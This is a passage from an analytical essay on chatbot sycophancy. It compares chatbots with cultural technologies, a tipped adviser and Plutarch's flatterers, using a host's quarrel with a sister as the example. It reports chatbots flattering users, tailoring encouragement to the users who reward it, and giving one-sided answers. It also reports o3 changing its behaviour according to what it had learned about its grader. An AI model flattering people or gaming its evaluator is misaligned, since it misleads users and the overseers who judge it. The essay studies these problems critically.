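Other critics would worry about chatbots whatever their training objective, because chatbots talk like people. Schneier objects to companies making chatbots say "I" and pretend to be thinking entities. First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots* quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who says that AI doesn't care whether you end a conversation to cook dinner or to kill yourself. A chatbot that sounds concerned is therefore misleading even when its advice is good.

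*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) adds that a chatbot has no fixed role. Users may treat it as an assistant, an expert, a collaborator or a confidant, and may switch between these within one conversation. A manager knows to discount an employee's praise because of the employee's role. A host using a chatbot to plan an event has no such cue, and may take "you were right" as an expert's verdict even though the chatbot was acting as an assistant a minute earlier, tidying up the guest list.

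To isolate the effect of dialogue, we can imagine a friendly chatbot that is not trained on user approval but is otherwise the same. Its developer rewards it only for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems and the capital of Australia. It would probably still affirm the user to some extent, since models learn from ordinary text to go along with users. But suppose it somehow never said anything false.

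It could still leave the host badly misled. Suppose ten facts bear on the quarrel, five favouring the host and five the sister, and each fact doubles the odds for the side it supports. Someone who heard all ten should end up where they started. The host begins at 50% and asks questions that bring out four facts on the host's side and one on the sister's. The odds that the host was right are then 2<sup>4</sup> / 2, or 8 to 1. A host who doesn't allow for the one-sided questions will be about 89% sure, even though every answer was true. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the danger similarly, comparing the chatbot to a mirror of the user's beliefs rather than a liar.

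A search engine could mislead the host in the same way if the host typed the same questions. But Germani and Spitale note that a search engine shows a range of sources, while a chatbot by default gives one coherent answer. Among those sources, the host might notice a page title that took the sister's side. A chatbot can therefore make users less likely to see an opposing view, even if it isn't trained on their approval.

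How a chatbot responds to people's views matters, as well as dialogue and manner. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and varied only the instructions on how to respond to people's views. That was enough to change how satisfied people were with their social lives. Dialogue might make affirmation more powerful, but testing this would require comparing an affirming chatbot with an equally affirming text that people couldn't reply to.

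On this view, the obvious remedy is to change the interface, for example by removing the "I" and the personality. That might stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a friend, but it probably wouldn't improve the host's judgement of the quarrel much, since warm wording made no significant difference to people's judgement in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

### A cultural technology, like print

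The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) regards chatbots as a cultural technology, not as minds. He defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as writing, printing and sound recording did, and calls language models a new form of information retrieval. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), including Shalizi, develop the idea in the *Science* paper *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers.

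They also compare language models with markets. A price summarises what many people know and want, but it loses most of the detail and can leave out serious harms. Carbon emissions, for instance, don't affect prices unless a government taxes them. Similarly, in the host's quarrel, a thumbs-up records how much the host valued the answer but leaves out the harm to the sister. Even a perfectly accurate measure of user approval would leave out that harm.

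Farrell and colleagues take a middle position on whether the difference is one of kind. They call large models "a new kind of cultural and social technology", but group them with print, markets and bureaucracies. They add that belonging to this group makes the models' potential impact greater, because print and markets helped to transform whole societies. They also insist that the models aren't intelligent agents. That claim looks weaker now that companies sell the models to carry out long tasks, but the comparison with print doesn't depend on it.

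They also correct the usual account of how societies cope with new information technologies. Editors, peer review and libel law tempered print, but they took long, deliberate effort to establish. Such safeguards work poorly for chatbots. No editor checks the chatbot's answer before the host sees it, and libel law helps the sister only if she finds out what the chatbot said about her.

*AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Farrell and Shalizi, points out one way in which feeds are more responsive than chatbots. The largest language models are so expensive to train that companies update them only at long intervals. The models behind feeds are cheaper and can change much faster, although a company can quickly change a chatbot's hidden instructions. The essay also distinguishes language models from print. Officials who consult a language model about government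 policy might get radically different answers because they worded their questions differently, whereas officials using the same printed manual would read the same text.

In *AI Is Not Your Friend* (2025), Mike Caulfield applies Gopnik's idea to flattery. He accepts that training on ratings teaches chatbots to exploit people's wish to be right, but thinks the larger mistake was to build chatbots that have opinions. Companies gave them personalities, and OpenAI reportedly instructed GPT-4o to "match the user's vibe". Caulfield calls social media a justification machine, where people find evidence for whatever they already think, and considers AI a more convincing and efficient one. The difference he describes is worrying, but it is one of degree.

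Caulfield's rule for chatbots is "no answers from nowhere". A chatbot asked to judge a haiku would explain how a formalist and an experimental poet might see it, with links to examples. Caulfield compares this to a map, which shows the whole area, rather than turn-by-turn navigation, which gives only the next instruction. The host would learn how an etiquette columnist, a family therapist and someone whose family had left them out might each view the party, and could read what each had written.

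This would restore some of what a page of search results provides, but it wouldn't remove the effect of training on user approval. If training still rewarded pleasing the host, the chatbot could pick a therapist who writes about setting boundaries and leave out the person whose family excluded them. In the experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, adding links to a neutral chatbot's answers didn't make people's queries or essays less one-sided. But that chatbot attached its links to a single answer, so the experiment didn't test Caulfield's design.

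Caulfield and Schneier both treat flattery as something companies chose. Companies can reduce it, but models will probably still learn some flattery from ordinary text even if their developers make no choice about it.

### An adviser paid in tips

Suppose the host takes the quarrel to a human adviser who works only for tips. The adviser talks to each client alone, forms an impression of them, tailors advice to them and learns over the years which advice earns tips. If learning from tips counts as training, this adviser has every feature in the table, so the combination could be new only among technologies.

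Changing the adviser's pay shows how much the objective matters. Someone on a fixed salary has less reason to please the host, though they may still prefer a pleasant conversation. Clients pay their lawyers too, but lawyers have professional duties and can lose their licences. The newspaper column *Your AI sycophant will see you now* (2026) describes a games company's chief executive who wanted to avoid paying more than $250 million to a studio the company had acquired. His lawyers told him that the plan would lead to lawsuits. A chatbot gave him a step-by-step playbook, which he followed, and a Delaware court ruled that he had breached the contract. One case can't show that lawyers are generally franker than chatbots, but it suggests that professional duties, which chatbots lack, may restrain human advisers more than the absence of any reward for pleasing people does.

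The tipped adviser also learns slowly. An adviser who saw 20 clients a week, 50 weeks a year, would receive 40,000 tips in a 40-year career. ChatGPT has asked users to compare answers millions of times a day, so OpenAI could collect that many reactions in about an hour.

### Plutarch on flatterers

The closest comparison may be with a person who profits by pleasing others, and writing about such people goes back to antiquity. *The Problem With AI Flattering Us* (Huffington, 2026) compares chatbots to the courtesans who flattered their way to status at royal courts, and concludes, "Now we're all royals". It cites Plutarch's essay *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*, from about 100 AD, which warns a prominent man about flatterers who win the confidence of the powerful.

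Plutarch's flatterer adapts himself to each person. With a huntsman he is mad about hunting. With a studious young man he grows a beard and talks endlessly about right-angled triangles, and with a rich drinker he shaves off the beard and laughs in the street. When Dionysius, the ruler of Syracuse, took up philosophy, his palace filled with dust from people drawing geometrical figures, and they lost interest when he did. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment adapted in a similar way, but more easily, learning to encourage only the users who would reward encouragement.

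Plutarch proposes testing a suspected flatterer by criticising a friend in front of him and then praising the same friend. The flatterer will agree both times, even claiming after the criticism that he has disliked the man for years. A true friend decides for himself, and Plutarch does not want one who merely nods along, "for my shadow better performs that function". Researchers now use almost the same test when they describe a quarrel to a chatbot from each side and check whether it clears both people of blame.

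He also noticed that flattery doesn't follow poor or obscure people. Flatterers wanted something in return, so most people never had one. A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *What to do about the sycophancy of large language models* (2026) wrote that technology has now "made bootlicking affordable for the middle class", and asked whether users' delusions resemble the madness of dictators who rename the months after themselves. Chatbots seem to differ from courtiers mainly in degree, since far more people can have one. But almost everybody had been protected by having too little to offer a flatterer. Under the safeguards test, a large enough increase in access can amount to a difference in kind, because it removes that protection.

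The comparison has limits. Germani and Spitale object to the word "sycophant" because it has always meant a person with a purpose. In ancient Athens it meant a malicious accuser. A language model, they argue, has no interests to advance, so they prefer to call it "complacent", meaning that it doesn't challenge the user's claims. They may be too confident about motives, given that late versions of o3 changed their behaviour according to what they had learned about their grader. But Germani and Spitale are right that blaming the model can distract from the people who chose its rewards.

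Plutarch's first test checks only whether someone's views change with yours, so it doesn't depend on motives. His better test is whether a service is meant to give pleasure or to help. A chatbot's training objective is the nearest thing it has to such an aim, which counts in favour of the approval argument. An outsider can run the first test in a few minutes, but only the company that trained the chatbot can apply the second.

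Plutarch says self-love makes everyone "his own foremost and greatest flatterer", so people welcome an outsider who confirms what they already think of themselves. He advises them to give up self-love and know their own faults. Germani and Spitale similarly recommend that people learn about confirmation bias, know that chatbots tend to follow the lead of a question, and practise wording questions to invite disagreement. A question like "Climate change is exaggerated, right?" invites agreement instead. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users have gone further and now use chatbots only for practical tasks.

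Another reader at Leiter Reports says that managers and professors have always faced this problem and that the same rules apply: ask for the truth, thank the chatbot for its criticism and watch for a slide back into praise. Plutarch would have seen a difficulty with these rules, because his most skilful flatterers also criticise, as cooks add something bitter to a sweet dish, but their frankness "winks while it frowns". A chatbot trained on approval might likewise learn the kind of bluntness that people enjoy. If the host asked for brutal honesty, it might give them a compliment phrased as criticism, such as that they are far too generous to their sister.
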